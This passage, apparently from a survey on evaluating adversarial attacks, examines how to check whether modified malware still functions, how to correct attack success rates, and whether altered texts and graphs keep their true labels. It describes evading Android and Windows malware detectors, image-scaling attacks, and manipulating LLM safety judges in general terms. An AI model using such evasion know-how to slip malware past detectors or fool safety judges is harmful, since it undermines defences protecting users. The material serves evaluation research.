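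They used the framework to examine a detector that matches programs against templates of malicious behaviour. They proved that it still recognises a known malicious program after code reordering, renaming or the insertion of commands that have no effect, but not after commands are replaced with equivalent ones. The proofs assume that the detector can always tell whether a stretch of code leaves a value unchanged, but this problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can solve it for every program.

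The proofs also cover only a small model language. A real Android app contains declarations, resources and compiled code that must agree with one another. A tool can break this agreement while making a change that is correct in theory, so someone still has to run the modified app to check that it works.

### A ladder of tests

Trial runs can expose a difference between two programs, but passing them does not rule one out. Suppose a programmer mistakenly changes "total < 50" in the delivery function to "total ≤ 50":

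| Order | Original charge | Modified charge |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $5 | $5 |
| $80 | $0 | $0 |
| $50 | $0 | $5 |

A test suite with only the first two orders passes the faulty version. The same limitation applies to the suite Υ in Definition 14.

For whole apps, testers use checks of increasing strength. Each catches some failures that the weaker ones miss:

| Test | What a pass shows | Failures that can remain |
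|---|---|---|
| The app builds | The tools could assemble a file | The device rejects the file |
| It installs | The device accepts the file | The app crashes as soon as its code runs |
| It launches | The app opens | Later screens crash, or background tasks fail |
| Its logs show no fatal error | The app ran for some time without crashing | A function silently stops working |
| Its execution trace matches | The app made the same monitored calls to the operating system | The run never reached the broken function, or the test did not record the values involved |

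An app for the online shop could open normally, display its products and log no errors, and so pass the first four tests, while charging the wrong delivery fee. A trace comparison would catch the error only if someone ordered exactly $50 of goods during the run and the test recorded the amount the app sent to the payment service.

The first few tests are especially weak for malware, because much of what it does happens in the background. *DroidBreaker* reviews ten earlier attacks on Android detectors and finds that two checked only whether the altered apps could be rebuilt. Most of the others also installed the apps, often by hand and for only a few apps. None compared execution traces or published the code for its functionality tests.

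Trace comparisons usually require only that the modified app make every call the original made, since it may also make additional ones. If the original makes no monitored calls during the test, the modified app therefore passes regardless of what the attack did to it. Testers should remove such programs beforehand, or at least count them separately.

### What happened when the apps ran

*DroidBreaker* applies all of these checks to its own attack and three earlier ones. The researchers used a physical phone because some malware behaves differently in an emulator. They ran each original app and its altered version for four minutes. An automated tool explored the app's screens in a fixed order while a monitor recorded calls related to storage, networking and communication between components. An altered app passed if it caused no fatal error, never ran the calls added by the attack, and made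 every monitored call that the original made.

The researchers had to repair the code for the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues twice, so it appears three times in the results. AdvDroidZero is a 2023 attack that needs no knowledge of the detector. ADE, from 2020, produced no usable apps from the new samples, so the researchers tested altered apps that its creators had published.

| Attack | Built and installed | No fatal errors | Same monitored calls |
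|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| After one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| After two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| *DroidBreaker* | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The first row gives the result against DREBIN. Against Sec-SVM, the original code built no apps. For the repaired attack, *DroidBreaker* reports 32 of 50 in its results table but 38 in the accompanying text.

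After the first repair, every app built and installed, but none of the 50 tested would run. Checking only installation would have given a functional rate of 100% instead of 0%. The apps failed because the insertion tool had added faulty system components to each one, and the phone rejected them at startup. This could happen even if the added code never executed, as had been argued. In ADE, some apps crashed because components were renamed inconsistently, so parts of the app still referred to them by names that no longer existed.

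The published code clearly failed in the new tests, but it may have worked better in the original setting, so these results do not prove that the apps of Pierazzi and colleagues were broken in 2020. Those altered apps had started on an emulator, whereas the new tests used a phone with Android 11. The new researchers also found that the attack was very sensitive to the versions of the tools involved, and they contacted its creators before settling on a configuration.

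The 18 apps that ran without errors but made fewer calls are harder to explain. *DroidBreaker* suggests that the added conditions affected execution even though the code behind them never ran. The apps may instead have behaved differently from one run to the next, but such variation should affect every attack, and only 4 of 50 apps failed the same test after the DroidBreaker attack. Variation between runs therefore probably does not explain most of the 18.

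The four failures also show that it is difficult to decide what to count. Two apps stopped working when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them without any other change. *DroidBreaker* describes this as unrelated to its attack, but an attacker who has to rebuild the app would still have a broken one. For the other two, the monitor could not reconstruct the list of calls, so the apps may have worked. Between 92% and 96% of the apps in this sample therefore still worked.

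The researchers compared rival attacks with their own, which they had developed alongside the test. Their attack discards in advance any change that prevents an app from building. They repaired the code for one rival attack, but judged that ADE would need a substantial rewrite and tested it on different apps. To avoid unrelated crashes, they excluded apps protected by packing, a common way of hiding a program's code. An independent team might find smaller differences between the attacks. The measurements cover only three of the ten earlier attacks, a narrow basis for the paper's conclusion that previous work systematically overestimates success.

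### Programs that behave differently each time

Comparing traces is harder when a program's behaviour varies from run to run. The behaviour can depend on the network, other running programs, the order in which parallel tasks run, and random choices in the code. Malware may also lie dormant for a while.

*Tarallo* addresses this problem with repeated runs. Its attack adds system calls to Windows malware, and it is designed so that each original call still starts from the same memory and register values. To check the result, the researchers ran every original and every altered program five times in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing suspicious software. Each run lasted up to 300 seconds. They then

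1. kept the calls, with their parameters, that occurred in all five runs of the original,
2. pooled the calls from all five runs of the altered program, and
3. counted functionality as preserved if the pool contained every call from step 1.

By this measure, 89% of the altered programs kept their original function. The figure reported for an earlier attack of the same kind was 100%, but it was not based on running each program several times.

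*Tarallo* calls 89% a lower bound, because random variation may have caused some of the failures. But repeated runs can also hide real damage. Suppose a program makes a certain call in 80% of its runs, and that the runs are independent. The original makes the call in all five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the other 67% of cases, the call drops out at step 1 and nobody checks whether the altered program still makes it. The number of runs changes both kinds of error:

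| Altered program | One run of each version | Five runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| Works as before, but fails the test | 16% | 0.01% |
| Never makes the call, and fails the test | 80% | 33% |
| Makes the call in only 20% of runs, and fails the test | 64% | 11% |

With single runs, a working program fails the test if the original happens to make a call and the altered one does not, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. With ten such calls, a working program fails about 83% of the time. Five runs almost eliminate this error, but the test then misses most of the real damage to calls that do not occur every time. The 89% could therefore be too low or too high.

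Testers can measure random variation by running the original program ten times, splitting the runs into two groups of five, and applying the same comparison to the two groups, where any failures must be due to chance. They can also rebuild the program without modifying it and test the result, which would identify cases like the two apps that failed after rebuilding alone. If 5% of unmodified programs and 11% of modified ones fail the comparison, the attack is probably responsible for only part of the 11%.

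Repeated runs cannot check behaviour that the sandbox never triggers. *Tarallo* used scripted clicks to get past dialogs, but reports that some programs still showed only limited behaviour.

### Correcting the attack success rate

An altered program should count as a success only if it both evades the detector and works. With N tested programs, the corrected attack success rate is

(number that evade and work) / N.

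The denominator of the corrected rate, N, includes programs that the tool failed to build. If 70 of 100 programs evade the classifier and 33 of those 70 still work, the corrected rate is 33%.

Many testers know only the two separate rates, because running every program is slow. It is tempting to multiply them. If 70% evade and 60% work, the product is 42%. This is correct if evasion and breakage are unrelated, but heavier changes may make both more likely. Suppose the attack changes half the programs lightly and half heavily:

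| | Light changes (50 programs) | Heavy changes (50 programs) | All 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Work | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Evade and work | 18 | 15 | 33 |

The attack succeeds on 33% of programs, not 42%, because many of the programs that evade detection are broken. The tool failures that Pierazzi and colleagues reported were most common for the high-confidence attack on the hardened detector, which suggests that this pattern is realistic.

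The product can also be too low. Suppose a tool produces no file for 40 of 100 programs, so those 40 neither work nor evade. If the other 60 all work and 50 of them evade, the separate rates are 60% and 50%. Their product is 30%, but the corrected success rate is 50%.

Without further information, a tester can only give a range. If a share e of the programs evades and a share w works, the share that does both lies between

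max(0, e + w − 1) and min(e, w).

For 70% and 60%, that is anywhere from 30% to 60%.

*DroidBreaker* multiplies each attack's evasion rate by its average functional rate, the share of modified apps that still work. With 40 queries per app, AdvDroidZero evaded DREBIN on 84% of apps in an older collection and 31% in a newer one. Its average functional rate of about 56% reduces these figures to 48% and 18%. The same correction lowers the DroidBreaker attack's rates from 94% to 86% and from 96% to 88%.

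The average functional rate may not suit both collections. AdvDroidZero modified about 3,800 components per app in the older collection and 9,300 in the newer one, so it may have broken more of the newer apps. If, hypothetically, 72% of the older apps and 40% of the newer ones still worked, the average would remain 56%, but the corrected rates would be 60% and 12%. Using the average for both collections would then considerably understate the older collection's result and overstate the newer one's.

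The choice of apps for the functional test also matters. AdvDroidZero passed the build and installation test on 66 of 100 apps and the log test on 42 of 50 (84%). The higher pass rate on the harder test suggests that most or all of the 50 had already passed the easier one. If so, the share of all altered apps that worked was closer to 37% (0.66 × 0.56). Multiplying the raw success rates by 56% would then overstate the attack's success, unless those rates already counted apps that failed to build as failures.

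A tester who cannot run every modified program should sample from those that evaded the detector in question. The functional rate in that sample estimates the probability that an evading program works. Multiplying it by the evasion rate therefore estimates the attack's success rate, whether or not breakage and evasion are related. For example, if 84 of 100 programs evade and 28 of a random 50 of those work, the estimated success rate is 0.84 × 0.56, or 47%. With a sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the functional rate runs from about 42% to 69%, so the success rate could be between about 36% and 58%.

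## Checking that modified text or graphs keep their true label

A tester has to judge whether the original's label is still correct for a modified film review, because reviews can't be run to compare their behavior as two versions of a program can. Changing a few words can turn a negative review into a positive one. If the classifier's answer then changes from "negative" to "positive", the new answer is right and the attack has failed.

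### Three definitions of a successful attack

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compared three definitions that give different answers in such cases. Let h(x) be the classifier's label for an input x, and c(x) the true label. The attacker may replace x with any x′ within distance r. The replacement counts as a success under

- prediction change, if h(x′) ≠ h(x);
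- corrupted instance, if h(x′) ≠ c(x);
- error region, if h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

Adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn x has a successful x′ within distance r. Robustness is the average distance from x to the nearest successful x′.

Take the negative review "The film is hardly memorable" and let the attacker replace one word:

| Changed review | True label now | Classifier's label, before → after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
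|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The film is barely memorable" | Negative | Negative → positive | Success | Success | Success |
| "The film is truly memorable" | Positive | Negative → positive | Success | Success | No success |
| "The film is truly memorable" | Positive | Negative → negative | No success | No success | Success |
| "The film is barely memorable" | Negative | Positive → positive | No success | Success | Success |

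Replacing "hardly" with "truly" changes the text's true label, so the classifier's prediction should change too. Only the error-region definition counts a changed prediction as correct and an unchanged one as an error. In the last row, the classifier was already wrong about the original, so the attacker gained nothing by changing it.

If no permitted change alters the true label, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. All three definitions agree if the classifier also labels every original input correctly. Image researchers could usually assume the first condition.

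When the conditions fail, the differences can be large. A classifier that is always right has no error region, so no attack on it can succeed, but the other two definitions may still rate it as fragile. They can also make a bad classifier look robust. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" only if every feature on a list is present, using inputs whose features are each present or absent at random. Suppose the true rule lists 2 features, and the learned rule lists those 2 and 18 others. Flipping the learned rule's answer takes about 10 feature changes on average, but reaching an input it gets wrong takes at most 3, because the attacker can make the true answer "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no".

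Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, but a tester needs the true label of every modified text to apply it. Most attacks on text use one of the other definitions and add automatic checks meant to keep the true label the same.

### What the automatic checks miss

Most checks require some measure of similarity to exceed a threshold. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For vectors u and v of length 1,

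‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos θ,

so a minimum cosine of 0.9 is the same rule as a maximum distance of 0.45, and a minimum of 0.5 is the same as a maximum of 1.

Word-vector checks compare each replaced word with its replacement. Even with vectors designed to group synonyms, a lenient threshold admits bad pairs. TextFooler, a widely used attack from 2019, requires a cosine similarity of only 0.5. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a TextFooler attack in which "riveting" became "baffling" and the label changed from positive to negative. A word-by-word check also has nothing to compare when an attacker inserts or deletes "not".

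Sentence-embedding checks turn each text into one vector and, like averaged word vectors, can miss a single word replaced by its opposite in a long review. TextFooler also applies such a check, requiring a similarity of at least about 0.88, but it still changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". The new phrase could mean "simply memorable" or "only just memorable", so even careful readers might disagree about its label.

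Checks on grammar and likelihood can miss changes in meaning. A grammar checker accepts "a winter's day" in place of "a summer's day". A language model may assign "a good film" and "a bad film" the same likelihood in a review, so a limit on the change in likelihood, like the one Kuleshov and colleagues use, may not prevent an attack from swapping one for the other. Some attacks use a language model to generate replacements that fit the context, and an antonym often does.

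In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether individual replacements preserved the meaning of a short passage. BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from a language model, had the strictest sentence threshold of the four attacks in the study (0.936) and the lowest average rating (1.85). Replacements from PWWS, which takes synonyms from a dictionary-like database, scored 3.83 when people saw only the two words but 2.70 when they saw the surrounding text, because a synonym may fit a different sense of the word from the one used in the passage.

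Similarity thresholds remain in use. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, analyse attacks on classifiers of financial news and define a paraphrase as any text x′ with

‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ ≤ η,

where e is the sentence embedding of a second model. A successful attack then shows that the two models disagree about the change. It doesn't show which of them is right.

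### Why attacks find the mistakes

An attack search makes gaps in label checking worse, because it keeps only changes that flip the classifier's label, and changes that reverse the meaning are especially likely to do so. Suppose an attack tries 1,000 changes on correctly labelled reviews. Of these, 100 reverse the true label, and the classifier correctly changes its label for 90 of them. The other 900 preserve the true label, and the classifier gets 45 wrong. The attack reports 135 successes, but the classifier is right in 90 of them (67%). If a better classifier still gets those 90 right but gets only 9 of the 900 wrong, the proportion rises to 91%, so the raw success rate is a worse measure of mistakes for better classifiers.

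*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports that, after synonym substitutions, people gave the same sentiment label to 85% of ordinary examples but only 71% of examples that a search had selected as vulnerable. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) concludes that testers should discard up to 70% of the adversarial texts that existing attacks produce, because their meaning has changed.

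### Tightening the checks to match human judgement

Morris and colleagues tested whether stricter thresholds could solve the problem. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings for each example. Raters saw both texts with the differences highlighted and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, an evolutionary search, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

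They then looked for thresholds at which people did agree on average, and arrived at 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They built an adjusted version of TextFooler with these thresholds and a grammar checker, and ran it against BERT, a language model that developers often adapt for classification:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original → adjusted | Success rate, original → adjusted |
|---|---|---|
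| Long film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The word threshold had the largest effect. Without it, the success rate on long film reviews returned to 87.1%. Without the sentence threshold it was 45.0%, and without the grammar checker it was 15.0%.

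Differences in the checks had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had higher reported success rates than GeneticAttack, but it allowed a word similarity as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75. When both used the same checks, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often on short film reviews (95.0% against 91.1% with the loose checks, and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones), but it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

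The adjusted success rates do not give the share of reviews that have a valid attack. An average rating of 4 still leaves some examples below 4. The strict thresholds also exclude many replacements that people accepted at lower similarity scores, as Hauser and colleagues point out. Both attacks replace single words, so neither tests whether a complete paraphrase would fool the model.

### Label preserved, meaning changed

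In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine word-replacement attacks on models that classify film and business reviews, and recruited 378 people to read the results. Each participant labelled five original and five altered texts as positive or negative. The texts were at most 50 words long. Participants saw them one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same text in this part of the study.

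Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. For BAE and CLARE, which both use a language model, the rate was 55.4%, little better than guessing between two labels. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, not significantly different from the rate for the originals.

Since people also disagreed with the dataset on 11.22% of the originals, the attacks did not cause every mismatch. Let e be this rate of disagreement, a the share of altered texts that received the dataset's label, and v the share whose true label survived. If people make mistakes equally often on both kinds of text, then

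a = v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e, so v = (a − e)/(1 − 2e).

This gives about 78% for all the attacks together, 57% for BAE and 96% for TextFooler. However, participants rated the altered texts less clear than the originals, at an average of 2.60 out of 4 against 3.44. They probably made more mistakes on the altered texts, which would make the true shares somewhat higher.

TextFooler's 96% is hard to square with the estimate of Hauser and colleagues that only about 4% of its successful attacks are valid. The two figures answer different questions. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement has an average rating of at least 5 out of 7 for preserving meaning. If a share q of replacements meets this standard and p(i) is the probability that an attack replaces i words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

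Σ p(i) · qⁱ.

For TextFooler, 24% of the replacements that people saw in context scored above 5. An attack that replaces one word would therefore be valid 24% of the time, and one that replaces three words 1.4% of the time. The same method gave about 1% for BAE. This calculation treats replacements as independent, so if good replacements tend to occur in the same texts, more attacks are valid than it predicts.

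The questions explain most of the apparent conflict over this one attack:

| Study | Question | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| *Is BERT Really Robust?* | Do people give both versions the same label? | 92% on short film reviews, 85% on sentence pairs |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Do people give the altered text the dataset's label? | 85.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | Do the changes preserve the meaning? | 3.28 out of 5 |
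| Hauser and colleagues | Does every replacement preserve the meaning? | About 4% |

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, also asked people whether the original and modified texts were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Morris and colleagues warn against asking about similarity, because two texts that share most of their words look similar even when one contradicts the other.

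A text modified to test a sentiment classifier must keep its true label but not necessarily its meaning, so replacing "romantic" with "funny" may be acceptable. For other classifiers, preserving the meaning is not always enough. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the true label.

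### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow to collect, so recent studies often use a language model to judge whether a change is valid. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack designed for few queries, used GPT-4o to assess the texts that several attacks produced. On film reviews, GPT-4o's score for preserved meaning ranged from 61% to 66% across the attacks. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original reviews correctly, so its ordinary errors explain only part of the shortfall.

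*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared such a judge with people. Its attacks reword prompts to make language models produce false statements, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judges whether the rewording is equivalent to the original. Two annotators applied the same instructions to 150 examples. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

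κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. Two judges who each accept half of the texts and agree on 82% of them have a kappa of 0.64. The model's kappa was 0.680 with one annotator and 0.639 with the other, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.634. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. That level of agreement still leaves many disputed examples.

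*Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) addresses a related task, rating how natural altered program code looks. It reports that its trained judge's score equaled the human score 65% of the time and was within one point of it 95% of the time.

A judge that agrees well with people on average can still fail on the examples that matter most. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studies judges that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. These judges had agreed closely with people on fixed test sets, but they did little better than chance on the output of attacks, and their errors inflated the reported success rates. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tests language-model judges against 15 kinds of attack and describes how small changes to a text can manipulate their verdicts. Neither paper measures errors in judging whether a label was preserved, but both give a reason to validate the judge on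 output from the attack under test. This is especially important if the attack uses the same judge to filter its candidates, because the search will then favour texts that the judge wrongly accepts.

### When an edge changes the true class

People can read an edited review to judge whether its label still holds, but they cannot look at a large network and see whether a node still belongs to the same class. Attacks on graph classifiers typically add or remove a few edges around a target node, on the assumption that so few changes leave its class intact. But most nodes in real networks have few edges, so even a few changes can replace all of a node's neighbours.

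Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, tested the assumption on artificial graphs generated from known probabilities. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes were connected with probability 0.63% if they were in the same class and 0.15% otherwise. Each node also had numerical features whose averages differed between the classes. From these probabilities, Gosch and colleagues could calculate the most likely class of any node before and after an attack, and they used this class as the true label.

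Adding edges to a graph can change a node's true label. Suppose a node's features give no information about its class. Each neighbour in class A multiplies the odds that the node belongs to A by about 0.63/0.15 = 4.2, and each neighbour in class B divides them by 4.2. A node with two neighbours in A and one in B is therefore 4.2 times as likely to be in A. If an attacker connects it to two more nodes in B, it becomes 4.2 times as likely to be in B, so a classifier that switches its prediction to B has not made a mistake.

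Gosch and colleagues connected target nodes to members of the other class and counted how many changed their most likely class:

| New edges | Weakly informative features | Strongly informative features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 3.4% |
| Two more than the node already had | 99.4% | 9.1% |

With the weakly informative features, the best possible classifier is right 68.4% of the time without the edges and 91.7% with them. With the strongly informative features, the edges improve its accuracy little, and few attacks change the true class. Whether a budget is safe therefore depends on how strongly the label is tied to the part of the input that the attacker can change.

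### Classifiers that stay fixed when they should change

If the true class changes and the classifier's answer does not, most robustness tests count this in the classifier's favour. Gosch and colleagues call it over-robustness. Let f be the classifier under test and g the reference that supplies the true class, and suppose that the two agree on the original graph. The altered graph is

- adversarial, if g keeps its answer and f changes;
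- over-robust, if g changes its answer and f does not.

Under the error-region definition, a classifier that was right about the original graph makes an error if it changes its answer when the true label stays the same, or keeps its answer when the true label changes. A test that looks only for adversarial graphs, which cause the first kind of error, can give a good score to a useless classifier, since one that gives every node the same label never changes its answer.

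Gosch and colleagues measured over-robustness as the share of a classifier's robustness that lies beyond the point where a node's true class changes. They defined robustness as the number of edge changes the classifier withstands relative to the node's number of edges. In one setting where edges mattered, the share was 30.3% for a graph convolutional network, a common model that combines a node's features with those of its neighbours. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels of other nodes along the edges, lowered the share to 20.9% without reducing accuracy on unaltered graphs. Under a stronger attack on the network without label propagation, the share was 11.4%.

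Robustness and accuracy can also appear to conflict when a test ignores changes of class. If the test requires the old label after the true one has changed, an accurate classifier must fail it. Gosch and colleagues proved that, under their definitions, this conflict disappears for a node newly added to a graph, because the best classifier can avoid both kinds of error.

On a citation network, a convolutional network's predictions for papers with a single link typically stayed the same after more than ten edge changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect that some of this stability is over-robustness, but they could not measure it directly because real graphs have no known reference classifier.

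Cioboata and Bildea (2026) report a similar result for text, using financial news, in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*. They used a language model to replace key terms with opposites, such as "profit" with "loss", in 317 sentences. FinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial text, kept its label in 288 of them (90.85%). It still labelled one sentence positive after "operating profit rose" became "operating cost rose". Cioboata and Bildea count every unchanged label as a successful attack, the reverse of the usual rule. They inferred the change in sentiment from a dictionary of opposites and report no human check of the new labels. Their count also includes sentences that FinBERT first labelled neutral, which might still be neutral after the swap, and it does not exclude originals that FinBERT had labelled wrongly. The examples are convincing evidence of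 a weakness, but the exact rate is uncertain.

### A procedure for judging and reporting

The following procedure uses human judges and applies to text. For graphs, a tester can replace the judges with a reference classifier on artificial data, and should report adversarial and over-robust cases separately.

1. Choose inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and state whether a valid change must preserve the label, the meaning or both.
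2. Recruit judges who understand the task and did not write the attacks. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), one group of people altered film reviews by hand and a separate group judged whether the sentiment had changed. Morris and colleagues suggest including some easy examples with known answers, to detect careless judges.
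3. Ask for the label without showing the original. Mix altered and original texts, and do not give one judge both versions. The originals provide a baseline. In one comparison in *Q-FAKER* (2025), people labelled 84% of originals and 82% of altered texts correctly, so the attack had cost little, although 82% alone might look poor.
4. If meaning matters, ask about it afterwards. Show both versions, highlight the changes, and ask whether they preserve the meaning.
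5. Collect several answers for each text and fix the rule for disagreement in advance. With five judges, for example, a text could need four matching labels, and any text without them would count as unclear. Disagreement is common. In the study by Morris and colleagues, the most popular of the five possible ratings received only about half of the ten votes.
6. Use a language model for the full set only after comparing it with people on a sample from the same attack. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. The tester can also correct the model's total by having people check samples of the texts it accepted and of those it rejected. If it accepts 70% of the texts, and people find 90% of the accepted texts and 20% of the rejected ones valid, the estimated valid share is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3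 × 0.2 = 69%.
7. Report the valid success rate as a share of all attacked inputs, with unclear cases as a range. Suppose an attack flips the classifier's label on 160 of 200 reviews, and the judges examine a random 100 of the 160. They find that 62 kept their true label, 23 changed it and 15 are unclear. The raw success rate is 80%. The valid rate is 0.8 × 0.62, or about 50%, if the unclear texts count as failures, and 0.8 × 0.77, or about 62%, if they count as successes. Sampling error comes on top of this range.

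## Checking plausibility, traces of tampering and preprocessing

An altered object that works and keeps its true label may still fail in practice. A person may find it odd, a simple rule may detect a trace of the tampering, or the system may clean the object before classifying it and so undo the change. Researchers often merge these problems, although each can occur without the others. All four messages below get past the toy spam filter if it reads them exactly as sent:

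| Message | Odd to a reader? | Trace for a simple rule? | Score after spell-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free prixe inside" | No, typing errors are common | No, many honest messages have them | 5, blocked |
| "Free prize inside", then "See you at the meeting" in white letters on white | No, the addition is invisible | Yes, hidden text | 3, delivered |
| "Free prize inside. The meeting is a purple lunch" | Yes | No | 2, delivered |
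| "Complimentary award inside" | No | No | 0, delivered |

### Cleaning before classification

Many classifiers receive a preprocessed version of the object. In the doctoral thesis *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space*, Quiring (2021) writes preprocessing as a function ρ: Z → Z that runs before the feature mapping φ, so the classifier computes on φ(ρ(z)). For example, some image classifiers accept only pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so ρ shrinks every photograph to that size. For programs, ρ may replace each macro, a programmer-defined shorthand, with the code it stands for.

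Pierazzi and colleagues require every expected cleaning step A to leave z′ unchanged, so that A(z′) = z′. If the mail server converts text to lower case, this requirement excludes every message with a capital letter, including the original spam and any legitimate email that begins with "Dear".

A weaker criterion is enough for a test of evasion. It asks only that the cleaned object still get the wrong label:

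m_t(φ(ρ(z′))) < 0.

An evading object that is a fixed point always meets this condition, because the classifier receives the very object that evades it. The converse fails, as a spell-checker shows. The following messages are already in lower case:

| Message | Score as sent | Score after spell-checking | Fixed point? | Evades after cleaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free prixe inside" | 2 | 5 | No | No |
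| "free prize inside. see you at teh meeting" | 3 | 3 | No | Yes |
| "free prize inside. see you at the meetting" | 5 | 3 | No | Yes |
| "free prize inside. see you at the meeting" | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |

The message with "meetting" evades the filter only because the spell-checker corrects the word during cleaning, which lowers the score. The filter doesn't count the misspelt word.

A spammer gains nothing from this trick, since spelling the word correctly works just as well. The same is true of any cleaning step that changes nothing when applied a second time, so that ρ(ρ(z′)) = ρ(z′). If z′ evades after cleaning, the attacker can send ρ(z′) instead, which also evades and is a fixed point. An attack then exists under one criterion exactly when it exists under the other, provided that the attacker can produce ρ(z′) and that ρ(z′) still meets the requirements on meaning and plausibility. A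 particular attack may still have different success rates under the two criteria if it doesn't clean its own output first.

This condition fails for image-scaling attacks, which Quiring studied in detail. When the simplest scaling method shrinks a picture from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224, it keeps one pixel in a hundred. An attacker who changes only those pixels can make the small picture show a dog while the large one still looks like a cat. The attack works regardless of the classifier or its training data, and it affected common libraries such as OpenCV and TensorFlow. The fixed-point criterion excludes this serious attack because scaling changes the picture. Sending the small picture instead would not help the attacker, since anyone can see the dog.

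When a system applies several cleaning steps, the tester has to run them together. Suppose a mail server removes quoted replies and signatures. A spammer lowers the score of "Free prize inside" from 5 to 1 by adding "See you at the meeting" in a fake quoted reply and "Meeting planner" in the signature. Removing either part raises the score to 3, but removing both returns it to 5. A tester who tried each step separately would count this failed attack as a success. The fixed-point criterion avoids this error because an object that no single step changes is also unchanged by any sequence of them.

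Pierazzi and colleagues also considered future defences. They argue that attacks often exploit brittle features, which are usually the first to change when a defender improves the classifier. For instance, an attack by Xu and colleagues on PDF malware detectors revealed that the presence of fonts strongly affected the result, although fonts do not make a file malicious. Quiring and colleagues left tabs and spaces alone when they disguised who wrote a program, because such layout is trivial to change. A tester can account for likely defences, including those not yet installed, by adding them to ρ, checking the classifier's label after cleaning, and reporting a success rate for each version of ρ.

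### Traces that a simple rule detects

An attack can survive preprocessing and still leave traces of tampering. Pierazzi and colleagues criticised an earlier Android attack by Rosenberg and colleagues because it relied on system calls with no effect, which a defender could remove after watching the app run, and because it left artifacts that were easy to detect without machine learning.

The extended version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original paper's criterion of robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts". The new name emphasizes what the attack leaves behind rather than what the system removes. The two criteria overlap, because a defender who can find useless code can often delete it. But correcting the misspelling "prixe" defeats an attack that left no usable trace, and hidden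 text can reveal an attack that no cleaning step would have stopped. A tester who adopts the new name should therefore still check whether the attack survives preprocessing.

The fixed-point form is too strict for cleaning but works well for checking for traces of tampering. Let A_r return the object unchanged if the rule r finds no trace, and an empty object if it finds one. Then A_r(z′) = z′ exactly when r finds no trace in z′.

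A trace is useful to a defender only if ordinary objects rarely show it. It is evidence of tampering only if the original lacked it. Suppose a tester tries three rules on a spam attack and obtains these hypothetical rates:

| Rule | Ordinary messages flagged | Original spam flagged | Altered spam flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains hidden text | 0.02% | 1% | 90% |
| Contains "meeting" | 12% | 1% | 100% |
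| Offers a prize | 0.5% | 95% | 95% |

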